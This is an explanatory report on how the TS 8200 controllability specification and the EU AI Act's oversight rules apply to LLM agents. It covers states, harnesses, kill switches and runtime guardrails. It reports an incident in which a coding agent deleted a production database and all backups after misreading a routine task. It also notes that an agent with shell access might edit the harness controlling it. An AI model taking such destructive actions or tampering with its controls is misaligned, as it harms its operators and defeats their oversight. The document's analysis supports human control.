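# Applying controllability standards to general-purpose AI models and autonomous agents

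## What the controllability standard asks of a system, and how an AI agent works

Controllability is the property of an AI system that lets a person, or another agent outside the system, intervene in how it works. In April 2024, ISO/IEC published an international specification, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, generally known as TS 8200. It applies to automated AI systems of all kinds, and its examples include a credit-scoring service and a car that changes speed. Since then, companies have put large numbers of AI agents to work. An AI agent here means a system built on a large language model that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal by using tools, with little human involvement between steps. It is not obvious whether a definition of control for automated systems in general also fits these agents.

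Suppose a rental company asks an agent to move its customer records from an old database table to a new one. The agent works in batches, copying each one and then deleting the originals. Halfway through, an employee notices that the new table has no column for phone numbers and presses stop, and the agent stops. Some records are now in the old table, and others are in the new one without their phone numbers. One batch may be in both, depending on when the employee pressed stop. In one sense the employee controlled the system, since it stopped when told to. But nobody at the company yet knows what condition the records are in, and stopping the agent did nothing to restore them.

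Real incidents can also happen too fast for anyone to stop the system. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident database, describes a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 inside the code editor Cursor. The agent misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the entire production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform. The outage lasted 30 hours.

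### The specification and its force

TS 8200 comes from SC 42, the joint committee on artificial intelligence of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The project began in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. The final draft went to a vote between December 2023 and February 2024, and ISO/IEC published the 34-page text on 10 April 2024.

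A technical specification ranks below an International Standard. ISO publishes one when the work is still under technical development or when its members cannot yet agree on a full standard. The document is meant for immediate use and to collect feedback, and ISO may later turn it into an International Standard. Compliance is voluntary. New Zealand and Canada have since adopted the text nationally, as Standards New Zealand's *Information technology* (2025) and CSA's *Information technology*. National adoption makes a document easier to cite in a contract or tender, but does not by itself oblige anyone to follow it.

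TS 8200 also has no direct role in European law. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists the draft harmonised standards meant to turn the EU AI Act's requirements into technical ones, and TS 8200 is not among them. Its influence is more likely to come through its vocabulary and its role in supporting human oversight, meaning human control and monitoring of an AI system. ISO/IEC calls controllability a technical prerequisite of such oversight because a person can only oversee a system whose interface lets them intervene. Separate documents deal with oversight itself, including ISO/IEC 42105 and prEN 18229-1, which also covers logging and transparency and is one of the January 2026 drafts listed in *AI Agents Under EU Law*.

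After its definitions, the document has five clauses. Clause 5 explains controllability, state and state transition. Clause 6 covers the characteristics of control, such as control points, transfer and cost. Clause 7 contains the requirements, with a separate set for systems that continue learning in operation. It also sets out a scheme of controllability levels. Clause 8 covers design, and clause 9 covers verification and validation, including functional and non-functional testing.

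### Two conditions, and a controller outside the AI

ISO/IEC sets two conditions for controllability. The system must be able to represent its states to a controller, through internal parameters or observable characteristics, well enough for the controller to control it. It must also be able to accept and execute the controller's instructions, which move it from one state to another. (Control theory has mathematical versions of both, called observability and controllability.) The agent in the database case met the second condition, at least for the instruction to stop. It is doubtful that it met the first, because a screen that reads "stopped" shows the employee nothing about the half-moved batch.

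A controller is an authorised human or another external agent that exercises control. ISO/IEC deliberately leaves open who or what is in charge, so a program can be a controller. An AI system cannot be its own controller, however, because ISO/IEC 22989, the terminology standard on which TS 8200 builds, specifies that something external controls it. TS 8200 accordingly treats a controllable AI system as a "system of systems", in which one part does the AI work and another part, which counts as external, makes control possible.

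The text gives little argument for this arrangement, but verification is one reason for it. According to ISO/IEC, controllability can be important for systems whose underlying techniques cannot offer full explainability or verifiable behaviour. If engineers cannot verify the AI part, they cannot verify a stop function inside it either, but they can separately test a switch or a few lines of ordinary software outside it. The engineering definition of control also supports the arrangement. To control something is to monitor its output, compare it with the expected output, and correct it when the two differ. An agent that has misread its task, as the one at PocketOS did, has the wrong expected output, so it would compare its actions with that and find nothing to correct.

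The word "autonomous" can mislead here. The terminology standard (ISO/IEC, 2022) reserves it for a system that can modify its own intended domain of use or its goal without external intervention, control or oversight. A system that works under such constraints is "heteronomous", so an agent with a working stop button is heteronomous, however many steps it takes alone. Nannini and colleagues regard autonomy in the standard's sense as science fiction, and use "full autonomy" for the fifth level of automation in the same standard.

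A controller acts on a system through control points, which are parts of the system's interface where control can take effect, such as a function, a physical switch or a component that receives signals. The span of control is the subset of control points that serves a particular purpose. In the database case, the employee may have several control points: the stop key, the setting that withdraws the agent's access to the database, and the command that restores a backup. The stop key is a sufficient span for halting the agent, but protecting the customer records also requires the backup. ISO/IEC counts control as effective only if the controller uses the correct span, the side effects are acceptable and the control works as intended. The employee's stop was at best partly effective by that test.

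### States and the finite state machine

Both conditions depend on system states, which ISO/IEC defines as stages or phases of a system's operation. Internal parameters and observable characteristics represent each state. A real system has too many parameter values to follow individually, so the designer groups them. ISO/IEC describes this as a mapping from a continuous parameter space to a discrete state space. If *x* stands for all the measured values at one moment, the designer chooses a function φ so that φ(*x*) is one of a short list of named states.

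The simplest model of this kind is a finite state machine, which has a finite number of states and transitions between them that may come with actions. In a driving assistant, for example, speed, steering angle and camera readings vary continuously, but a designer might define only four states. In *standby* the driver steers. In *assisting* the system steers. In *handover* the system still steers but sounds an alarm to call the driver back, and in *stopped* the car stands still with its hazard lights on. The table gives the next state for each of four possible events.

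| Current state | Driver presses the button | Driver takes the wheel | Cameras lose the lane | Ten seconds pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standby | Assisting | Standby | Standby | Standby |
| Assisting | Handover | Standby | Handover | Assisting |
| Handover | Handover | Standby | Handover | Stopped |
| Stopped | Stopped | Standby | Stopped | Stopped |

The table defines a function δ, with next state = δ(current state, event). A tester can try all sixteen cells. The tester can also confirm a general property, such as that taking the wheel leads to *standby* from every state, which is the kind of assurance a stop button should give.

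ISO/IEC makes four recommendations for the design of states, and the driving assistant satisfies them all. Every state should be meaningful to the system's business logic; each of the assistant's four states corresponds to a different answer to who is driving. A state should last long enough for tests and specific operations on it. Qualified people should be able to observe it by technical means, such as logs, debugging tools and breakpoints. It should also be possible to enter the state through a set of defined operations; for example, an engineer who wants to examine *handover* can enter it by covering the cameras.

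The designers then classify each state as safe or unsafe. A safe state neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. All other states are unsafe, and ISO/IEC expressly includes uncertain states among them. The half-moved customer table therefore counts as unsafe until somebody has checked it, even if the check finds every record intact.

A system's safety is separate from whether it operates as specified. In an example from ISO/IEC, an AI system blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts that the applicant will not repay. The system has failed to operate as specified, but it has not entered an unsafe state. A system can also cause harm while operating as specified, as when an agent deletes exactly the table that a careless instruction named.

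The worst case is the out-of-control state, an unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or carry out feasible control instructions. ISO/IEC mentions interrupted communication, defects, lack of resources and security problems as possible causes. A driving assistant whose computer freezes while it is steering is out of control in this sense. The agent in the database case is not, because it did stop, and the problem there is uncertainty about the records.

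### Transitions, handovers and their cost

A transition begins when an outside controller starts it, when defined conditions trigger it automatically, or when an external event forces it. ISO/IEC divides what follows into up to two subprocesses. In "launching", the system starts the internal operations that the new state requires. In "adaptation", which does not always occur, the system adjusts to how its surroundings react. For example, when a car moves from low to high speed, air resistance and stability change, and the stability program must adjust its parameters until the car settles. The system is unstable during adaptation, and a controller observing it during this period sees neither the old state nor the new one.

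If a transition fails, configured operations such as a reset can return the system to its original state so that it can try again. But ISO/IEC warns that some changes to a system's environment, or to the objects it operates on, cannot be reversed, and asks users to consider this carefully in fields such as material processing and manufacturing. The same caution applies to databases. Unlike metalwork, however, software can use atomic operations, which TS 8200 defines as operations that take place either completely or not at all. If the agent had copied and deleted each batch in one atomic operation, a stop between batches would have left every customer in exactly one table, although the phone numbers would still have been missing from the new table.

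Control can also pass from one controller to another. A controller *engages* control by taking over a set of control points and *disengages* by releasing them. Together, these make up a transfer of control. The transfer covers only the handover, so a night-shift engineer who receives the access keys to a running agent has engaged control even if the engineer does nothing until morning. Ideally, according to ISO/IEC, a transfer involves reasonable time, space, energy and complexity, with minimal interruption on both sides, but either side may be uncertain while it happens; for example, the engineer may not know what the agent was doing at the moment of the handover.

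Every use of control also has a cost. The cost of control includes the resources spent, such as time, energy and material, and all external effects, including side effects. When the employee stops the migration, the cost is the second it takes plus any effect the half-finished migration has on the business. This cost is hard to estimate in advance because it depends on when the employee presses the key.

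### How an agent run works

ISO/IEC 22989 defines an "AI agent" as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and takes actions to achieve its goals. This definition is broad and would also cover many thermostats. Nannini and colleagues give a description closer to current products, in which an agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls external tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each one, takes actions that change things outside itself, such as sending emails or modifying databases, and adjusts its plan according to the results.

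*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent in engineering terms as a language model plus a harness. The model is a function that takes in a context (text, and sometimes images or video) and returns an output. By itself, it keeps no memory between calls and can only return that output. The harness is the ordinary software around the model. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines, among other things, what the model sees, which tools it may call, where state is stored, how the system recovers from failures and when execution may stop.

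A run is one execution of an agent on a task, and it consists of a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something, such as run a command. After a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final message, and control then goes back to the user.

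At the rental company, a run might begin with the employee typing the request. The model returns a call to list the tables, and the harness runs the query and appends the answer. The model then returns a call to create the new table, another to copy the first thousand records, another to delete the originals, and so on. Between calls, the harness can refuse the next one, ask a person for approval or end the run. Once a call is running, its effect on the database is already under way.

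The division of labour between model and harness resembles the "system of systems" in TS 8200. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) assigns reasoning entirely to the model, and execution, memory, message routing and logging to the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists a "verification and governance layer" among the harness's six components. The harness is therefore an obvious place to look for control points, but it also gives the model the means to act, so it is a less independent controller than a separate emergency switch would be.

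An agent's short-term memory is its context window, the maximum amount of text that the model can process in one call. The agent may also keep a working scratchpad and a long-term store that outlasts the run. When the context window nears its limit, the harness compacts the history by replacing the full record with a shorter one. Bolin explains that in Codex, the compacted version includes an encrypted item that preserves the model's understanding of the conversation. The user's machine stores this item and passes it back but cannot read it. The harness therefore holds information that helps determine the agent's next action but cannot be inspected there.

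An agent can also start sub-agents to do parts of its task. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, each sub-agent in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has its own context window, and its tool calls stay out of the parent's context. The parent receives only a summary when the sub-agent finishes.

According to the same guide, pressing the Escape key in Claude Code cancels the running tool call, and the agent then waits for instructions. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so users can restore earlier versions. It cannot make such checkpoints for actions on databases and other remote systems. For those, Anthropic refers users to permissions, which act before the tool call takes effect. An agent of this design therefore has a clean stopped state but no defined operation for restoring the database in the opening case.

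How serious this is under TS 8200 depends partly on whether the database is part of the system. If it is, the system is in an uncertain and hence unsafe state, but if the database belongs to the environment, the half-moved records are a side effect. ISO/IEC defines a complete system as including all the equipment, programs and services it needs for self-sufficient use in its intended environment, which supports either reading. The practical result is much the same, because a state that leads to unwanted consequences is unsafe whether they occur in the system or in its environment.

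### Where agents strain the model

The first difficulty is that an agent's actions are open-ended. The driving assistant has four events and four states. Codex's default tool is a shell, which takes a command as text and runs it. Claude Code can likewise run any command that its user could run from the terminal. Nobody can draw up a table of next states for all possible commands, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run: with only ten commands to choose from, a run of 100 steps has 10¹⁰⁰ possible courses. The model also samples its output, so the same context can lead to different actions, and δ no longer gives a single next state. ISO/IEC accepts that "unidentified states can always exist", because nobody can determine the whole output range of a deep learning model in advance. It still asks designers to check the completeness of their states, and a designer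 could define a few coarse ones, such as "waiting", "running a read-only command" and "changing data". It is an open question whether states this coarse contain enough information for a controller to act on.

Runs are also long. Bolin says that a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and some runs continue with nobody present. Anthropic says that a cloud session in Claude Code keeps going after the user has closed the laptop. During a long run, the context that guides the agent's behaviour changes. Anthropic warns that compaction can lose detailed instructions from early in a conversation, and recommends that users put lasting rules in a file. An employee who typed "leave the billing table alone" at nine cannot be sure that the instruction is still in the context at noon. The individual steps, however, may each take only a second or two, which is hard to reconcile with the recommendation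 that a state last long enough for someone to test it.

Finally, many agents can run at once. Besides sub-agents, Claude Code has experimental "agent teams", in which independent sessions share a task list and send each other messages. A user can also fork a session, which copies its history into a new one and leaves the original in place. TS 8200 provides for systems with several components, each with its own facilities for control and observation. But the number of joint states multiplies with each added component, so ten driving assistants with four states each have 4¹⁰ combinations, a little over a million. This hardly matters when the cars are on separate roads, because each driver can ignore the other nine. Ten agents that write to the same database cannot be treated separately, because an employee who stops one may leave the other nine working on records that the stopped agent has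 only half moved.

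## The view that existing standards already cover agents

One view is that these difficulties don't require a new standard, because an agent is an AI system like any other. The existing rules already leave it to a system's developers and operators to determine what control it needs. The European Commission takes this position on the EU AI Act, and the same reasoning extends to TS 8200.

### The argument from technology neutrality

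A rule is technology-neutral if it sets out what a system must achieve without naming a technique. The AI Act does not define an agent. Nannini and colleagues consider this deliberate, arguing that the legislature regulated AI systems by their function to avoid amending the definition whenever architectures changed. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Agents meet every element of this definition. An agent that waits for confirmation before each action and one that works alone all night differ only in their level of autonomy. Accumulating information in memory counts as adaptation, and tool calls influence virtual environments.

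The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help desk for the law, acknowledges that people use the term "agent" inconsistently. It concludes that agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model "are sufficient to cover AI agents", a conclusion quoted in *Agents and the EU Act* by the security company Netskope. The rules for both therefore apply to agents.

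The same argument works for TS 8200, where the designer chooses the states and a program can be the controller. One state can group any number of situations, as each of the driving assistant's four states does, so the number of commands an agent could run matters less than it first seems. The designer of the rental company's migration agent could choose five states: *waiting*, *reading*, *changing data*, *awaiting approval* and *stopped*. A program in the harness could move the agent to *awaiting approval* whenever the model outputs a delete request. The program responds to the request it receives regardless of the earlier steps in the run, so it doesn't matter that the model samples its output. A tester could then check that every delete request leads to *awaiting approval*, much as they would check a cell in the driving assistant's table. The harness must be able to recognise a delete request,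 which is easier with a fixed set of database tools than with a shell.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market or into service, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build measures into the system, where technically feasible, or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reprints the article's text.

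The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure so that it halts in a safe state. All these requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

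Nothing in this list requires a person to approve each step. Article 14 imposes such a requirement only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. The legislature stated this duty explicitly for biometric identification, which suggests that other high-risk systems can operate without it. An agent that makes two hundred tool calls between check-ins could therefore comply in principle.

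Proportionality can also make the requirements for agents stricter. A company that removes approval steps so that an agent can run overnight has made the agent more autonomous, and must compensate with stronger oversight of another kind. TS 8200 would allow a program to be an agent's only controller, but Article 14 requires the overseers to be natural persons. A program may detect a problem and block the call, but a person must still be able to understand the system and interrupt it.

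### Which agents fall under it, and when

Article 14 applies to AI systems, not to general-purpose models as such. Nannini and colleagues explain that when an agent is built on another company's model, the Act regulates the model and the agent separately. The model falls under Chapter V, which places obligations on the model's provider. The agent is an AI system, and if it is high-risk, its provider must comply with Chapter III, which includes Article 14. A firm that sells a CV-screening agent built on another company's model is therefore responsible for designing the agent's oversight. The model company has that responsibility only if it also provides the agent.

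The high-risk category includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI in certain products. Nannini and colleagues classify a recruitment agent as high-risk, but for an ordinary coding agent they list only the Act's transparency duties. The agent that moved the rental company's records would probably fall outside Article 14.

The European Commission's interpretation of "intended purpose" may lead to more agents being classified as high-risk. Under its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the rest of the marketing promotes them. This could affect any company that advertises an agent as able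 to do all kinds of office work. A deployer that changes a system's purpose can also take on the provider's obligations, as the rental company might if it used a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026), the Commission would also treat a combination of systems as a single system where, for example, agents supply data to a system that makes decisions. The guidelines are not binding, even once final, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation.

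No provider has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The legislators gave delays in preparing standards as one of their reasons. They did not defer the obligations for general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes.

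A high-risk system already in use when the new date arrives comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is unclear whether replacing the model in an otherwise unchanged harness would count as a significant change. If it would not, a company could keep upgrading the model in an agent it launched in 2027 without ever having to comply with Article 14.

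### Guidance, requirements and harmonised standards

The documents that spell out these duties are not equally binding. Organisations can depart from guidance without being non-compliant, because it only contains recommendations. An auditor can find a requirement met or unmet, but requirements apply only to organisations that adopt the standard or sign a contract that includes it.

A harmonised standard also carries a legal presumption of conformity. The European Commission requests the standard from a European standards organisation, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal of the EU. Under the rule restated in the Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, authorities must then presume that a high-risk system that conforms to the standard meets those requirements of Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers. Providers may ignore the standard,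 but they must then show by other means that their oversight is adequate.

ISO/IEC 42105 is a guidance document. Its scope, reproduced by Serbia's standards institute in *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (ISS, 2025), includes the sentence "This document extends ISO/IEC TS 8200." It adds guidance on the people who intervene, for all types of organisation and the whole life cycle of a system. Its latest recorded stage is 40.20, the ballot on the draft international standard, which opened on 24 November 2025 and closed in February 2026. Critics object that ISO/IEC 42105 assumes a bounded system, but even if nobody disputed the text, it would not give a provider a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

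The European draft prEN 18229-3 could cover agents. At the start of 2026, prEN 18229-1 covered human oversight, logging and transparency. Part 1 now covers only logging, and human oversight has its own Part 3. *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, a comment page run by the British standards body BSI, gives the scope of Part 3 as "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" for human oversight and does not restrict it to a particular sector. DIN, the German standards body, published the English version as *AI trustworthiness framework* on 7 August 2026, and the public enquiry on the draft closed on 7 October.

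A draft standard can still change a good deal after its enquiry. EN 18286, on quality management, failed to win enough national votes in its enquiry in January 2026 and attracted 1,288 comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). Its drafters revised it, and by July it had become the first published standard in support of the AI Act. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

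| Document | Content | Latest stage | Presumption of conformity with the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS 8200 | Requirements and guidance on controllability | Published April 2024 | No |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance on human oversight | Draft; ballot closed February 2026 | No |
| prEN 18229-3 | Requirements and guidance on human oversight | Draft; enquiry closed 7 October 2026 | Only if the Commission cites it in the Official Journal |
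| EN 18286 | Requirements and guidance on quality management | Published July 2026 | Yes, since 14 October 2026 |

### What the European oversight draft could mean for an agent

The clause titles of prEN 18229-3 are the best evidence that the existing framework can accommodate agents. Only the table of contents can be read without buying the draft, so everything here about agents is inferred from those titles.

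One clause concerns the "reaction timeframe". For an agent, this would presumably be the time available between the first sign of trouble and the harm. Intervention in real time works only if

*t*(notice) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) < *T*,

where *T* is the time until the harm is done. At PocketOS, the deletion took nine seconds. If a monitor had needed one second to raise an alert and the harness another to cancel the command, a person would have had less than seven seconds to read the alert, understand it and decide.

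The draft also has a clause on "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", which suggests that the drafters do not expect a person to be able to step in every time. A provider would probably have to document why no one can react quickly enough and choose a different measure. For an agent with access to a production database, that measure could be a permission gate that holds every delete request until somebody answers, which removes the time pressure because nothing is deleted in the meantime. It could also be a backup that the agent has no credentials to change.

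Another clause is titled "Overload and conflict". Agents could easily overload the person supervising them. If one employee supervises ten agents that each make 300 tool calls an hour, and a monitor flags two per cent of those calls, the employee receives 60 alerts an hour and will probably start to dismiss them unread. The draft's separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it would be relevant here. "Conflict" may refer to contradictory instructions, for example when one engineer tells an agent to resume and another tells it to stop.

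The draft divides oversight measures into three categories, which a company could match to what the agent is doing:

- **Retrospective review** would mean reading the log after a run. It suits work that nobody has used yet, such as a draft report or code on a separate branch, because an error found the next morning has not done any damage.
- **Alert-triggered intervention** would let the agent work unattended until a monitor calls a person, for example when the agent tries to open a table outside its task. It depends on the monitor recognising trouble in time.
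- **Continuous monitoring** would mean that someone follows the run as it happens. A company could afford this for a one-hour migration of customer records, but hardly for every agent that runs overnight.

Approval of each step is not one of the three categories, although it may fall under one of them. This fits the reading of Article 14 as a duty to oversee a system, but not necessarily to confirm each action it takes.

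The draft then sets functional requirements for four kinds of intervention, whose names closely follow Article 14. "Disregard" is straightforward when an agent only gives advice, because the employee can read its migration plan and not use it. Once the agent has carried out a tool call, there is nothing left to disregard. "Override" would mean replacing the agent's decision with a person's, for instance by adding the missing phone column to its command before the harness runs it. To "reverse" the migration, the employee would restore the old table from a backup, but there is no comparable operation for an email the agent has already sent. "Safe state transition" would cover a stop that first lets the agent finish the current batch.

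### What neutrality leaves open

Even if the existing rules cover agents, a company may not know whether its agent complies, and some agents may be unable to comply. Nannini and colleagues find that agents satisfy every element of the Act's definition, but they also conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways during operation cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. Providers could not lawfully put these agents on the market once the high-risk rules take effect.

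The problem with TS 8200 arises before control is tested, when someone has to choose the agent's states. Suppose two companies sell the same migration agent. One defines the five states described above, and the other defines only *running* and *stopped*. The second company can claim to have followed ISO/IEC's recommendations for designing states, because both of its states are meaningful to the business, last long enough to test, appear in the logs and have a command that leads to them. But *running* includes both reading a customer's address and deleting the backups, so a controller who sees only that label cannot tell whether to intervene.

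The function φ assigns a named state to each set of measured values. A set of states is useful only if φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*y*) whenever situations *x* and *y* call for different instructions. ISO/IEC's first condition for controllability implies something similar, because it requires the controller to learn enough about the system to control it. The designer must still judge which situations call for different instructions. Classifying states as safe or unsafe does not solve this. *Running* can lead to an unwanted deletion, so strictly it is an unsafe state, and the agent would be in an unsafe state whenever it did any work.

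The draft prEN 18229-3 is unlikely to supply the missing detail. Its clauses on override, reversal and safe state transition all begin on the same page, and the next topic starts on the following page. That is enough space to require a safe state, but not to define one for a coding agent, a recruitment agent and a medical device.

Supporters can reply that no general standard lists the states of particular systems. The four states of the driving assistant also came from its designer, and nobody concludes from this that TS 8200 does not apply to cars. The detail could come in a separate document on agents that uses the same definitions, and the Commission has yet to publish its guidelines on how to apply the requirements for high-risk systems. Some national authorities have not waited. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, had its *Human oversight guideline* (2025) ready in December 2025, for use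 until harmonised standards arrive. This is a fair defence of how the rules are built, but supporters must also accept that, for now, the provider decides what its agent's states are and is then judged by its own list. According to Nannini and colleagues, the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents as of early 2026. They also cite a report by The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, which expects that the technical standards will not fully address the risks from agents.

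Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete, testable standards, almost any implementation could pass as compliant, especially if auditors accept justifications written after the fact. One item on their example checklist is whether there is a stop button that lets a person intervene. The rental company's agent would pass this item because it had a working stop key.

Their alternative is to test the oversight itself. People would supervise a system for a set period while researchers measured whether they noticed errors, intervened when necessary and corrected bad decisions. For the migration agent, a tester could deliberately leave the phone column out of the new table, then record how many batches the agent moved before the overseer stopped it and whether every record was still recoverable. Such a trial is a better test than the checklist because it does not depend on the provider's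 choice of states. But Langer and colleagues acknowledge that these studies are expensive and that their results may not carry over to other contexts. A general-purpose agent's context can change with the next request, so an overseer who catches a missing column during a migration may still miss a wrong amount when the same agent sends invoices.

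## The view that control must sit in the software around the model

A middle position holds that TS 8200 fits agents under two conditions. First, "state" must mean the state of the run and its environment, such as which tool calls have finished and what the database now contains, because ordinary software can record both. Second, the control points must be in the harness or other software outside the model, where the model cannot alter them. A controller then does not need to know how the model reached a decision. Even if the model misreads its task, it can only request tool calls, and the harness can check each request against a record that the model did not write.

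Most of the work behind this position comes from computer security and software verification. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) treats a guardrail as control over state transitions, which is close to the standard's vocabulary. The model proposes an action, and separate software decides whether to allow the transition the action would cause.

### The interruptibility principle

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an AI safety research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, supports the same division. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles, including interruptibility, which means that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with their means of doing so. For the agent that moved the rental company's records, pausing would mean holding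 its next tool call, and redirecting would mean telling it to add the phone column before it continued.

Bengio and colleagues want developers to build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, as system privileges. An instruction inside the loop is only more text in the model's context, so its effect depends on what the model outputs next. Singapore's IMDA, which regulates media and digital technology, published a case study on OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent with few built-in security controls. According to Bengio and colleagues, the study recommends running kill switches on a control plane separate from the agent, for example in the infrastructure. A harness on the same machine as the agent does not automatically meet this condition, since an agent with shell access may be able to edit the harness's files.

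Intervention should also be graduated. A developer should provide ways to slow, pause, isolate and terminate an agent, while the deployer decides how serious an anomaly must be to trigger each one. IBM's "containment ladder", which the companion report cites, starts with limits on the rate of tool calls and ends with a kill switch from which the agent cannot recover.

Whoever controls the execution environment has to revert the agent's effects as well as halt it. That may be the deployer, the platform provider or both. The rental company runs its own database, so it would have to restore the records even if another firm built the agent. Google Cloud proposes grouping an agent's actions so that each group can be undone together. This resembles what ISO/IEC call a transaction, a set of related operations that is atomic, consistent, isolated and durable.

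The principle reflects agreement among experts and companies, which is weaker evidence than a test. Bengio and colleagues also exclude one important risk from the companion report. Its controls address agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, but not agents that work as engineered and effectively pursue misaligned goals.

### From standards to runtime rules

A company that accepts the principle still has to decide what its harness should check. Koch (2026) argues in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* that standards supply objectives for these checks but not executable policy. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, describes how an organisation should manage AI, but it does not define a policy language or list permitted actions. An organisation could therefore satisfy it while its agent has no meaningful runtime controls. Koch relies on public descriptions of the standards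 and does not discuss TS 8200, which is more technical. The argument still applies, because TS 8200 leaves the designer to choose the states and control points.

Koch's method rewrites each objective as a tuple of seven elements:

κ = ⟨*a*, *x*, *r*, φ, δ, ε, *o*⟩

Here *a* is whoever acts, *x* the type of action, *r* the resource it affects and φ the condition under which the control applies. (This φ is unrelated to the function that maps measured values to states.) The decision δ can be to allow, deny, escalate, rewrite or only log the action. ε is the evidence the control leaves, and *o* is the person or department responsible for the control. In Koch's example of a purchasing agent, the objective of controlling spending becomes a rule that purchases above €5,000 need human approval. The harness can read the amount before the order goes out, and the approval leaves a record.

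Other objectives are harder to enforce this way. Koch rates a requirement that supplier rankings be fair, explainable and contestable as hardly enforceable at runtime, and assigns it to design, audits and human review. In *Beyond Task Success*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) use four questions to decide where a requirement belongs. Can the harness observe the event before or as it happens? Is the rule clear enough to automate? Can an intervention come early enough without defeating the task? Could someone later reconstruct from the logs whether the rule held? A requirement is a candidate for runtime enforcement if the answer to the first three is yes. If only the fourth answer is yes, an auditor has to check the requirement afterwards. Both papers offer a way of sorting requirements, but neither includes experiments showing that companies that use it end up with safer agents.

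### Enforcing rules over a finite set of states

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such rules and software that enforces them. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement action. One rule, triggered by a bank transfer, checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, requires the user to confirm. In tests, the rules stopped over 90% of unsafe code executions and all hazardous actions by simulated household robots. But such a rule reacts only when a violation is about to happen, which may be too late.

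In *ProbGuard*, Wang and Wei (2025) try to predict violations. One of their examples is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Leaving to fetch a parcel doesn't break this rule, but the risk grows with every minute the robot stays away.

The designer first writes predicates, statements that are either true or false at any moment. The stove rule needs three: the stove is on, the robot is in the kitchen, and ten minutes have passed. Each combination of true and false values is a state, so *n* predicates give at most 2ⁿ states, or eight in this case. The designer then removes the impossible combinations and marks the unsafe ones. TS 8200 describes this mapping from many measured values to a few states.

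The robot then performs the task repeatedly, and the software counts how often it moves from each state to each other state. If *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of moves from state *i* to state *j*, *n*ᵢ the number of all moves out of *i*, and *k*ᵢ the number of states that can validly follow *i*, the estimated probability of the move is

*P*(*j* | *i*) = (*n*ᵢⱼ + 1) / (*n*ᵢ + *k*ᵢ).

The added 1 prevents a possible move from receiving a probability of zero just because it never occurred in the sample. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The software uses this chain to calculate, for every state, the probability that the robot will never reach an unsafe state. It intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold θ that the user sets. If θ is 0.9, for example, the software intervenes when the robot's probability of staying safe is 0.86.

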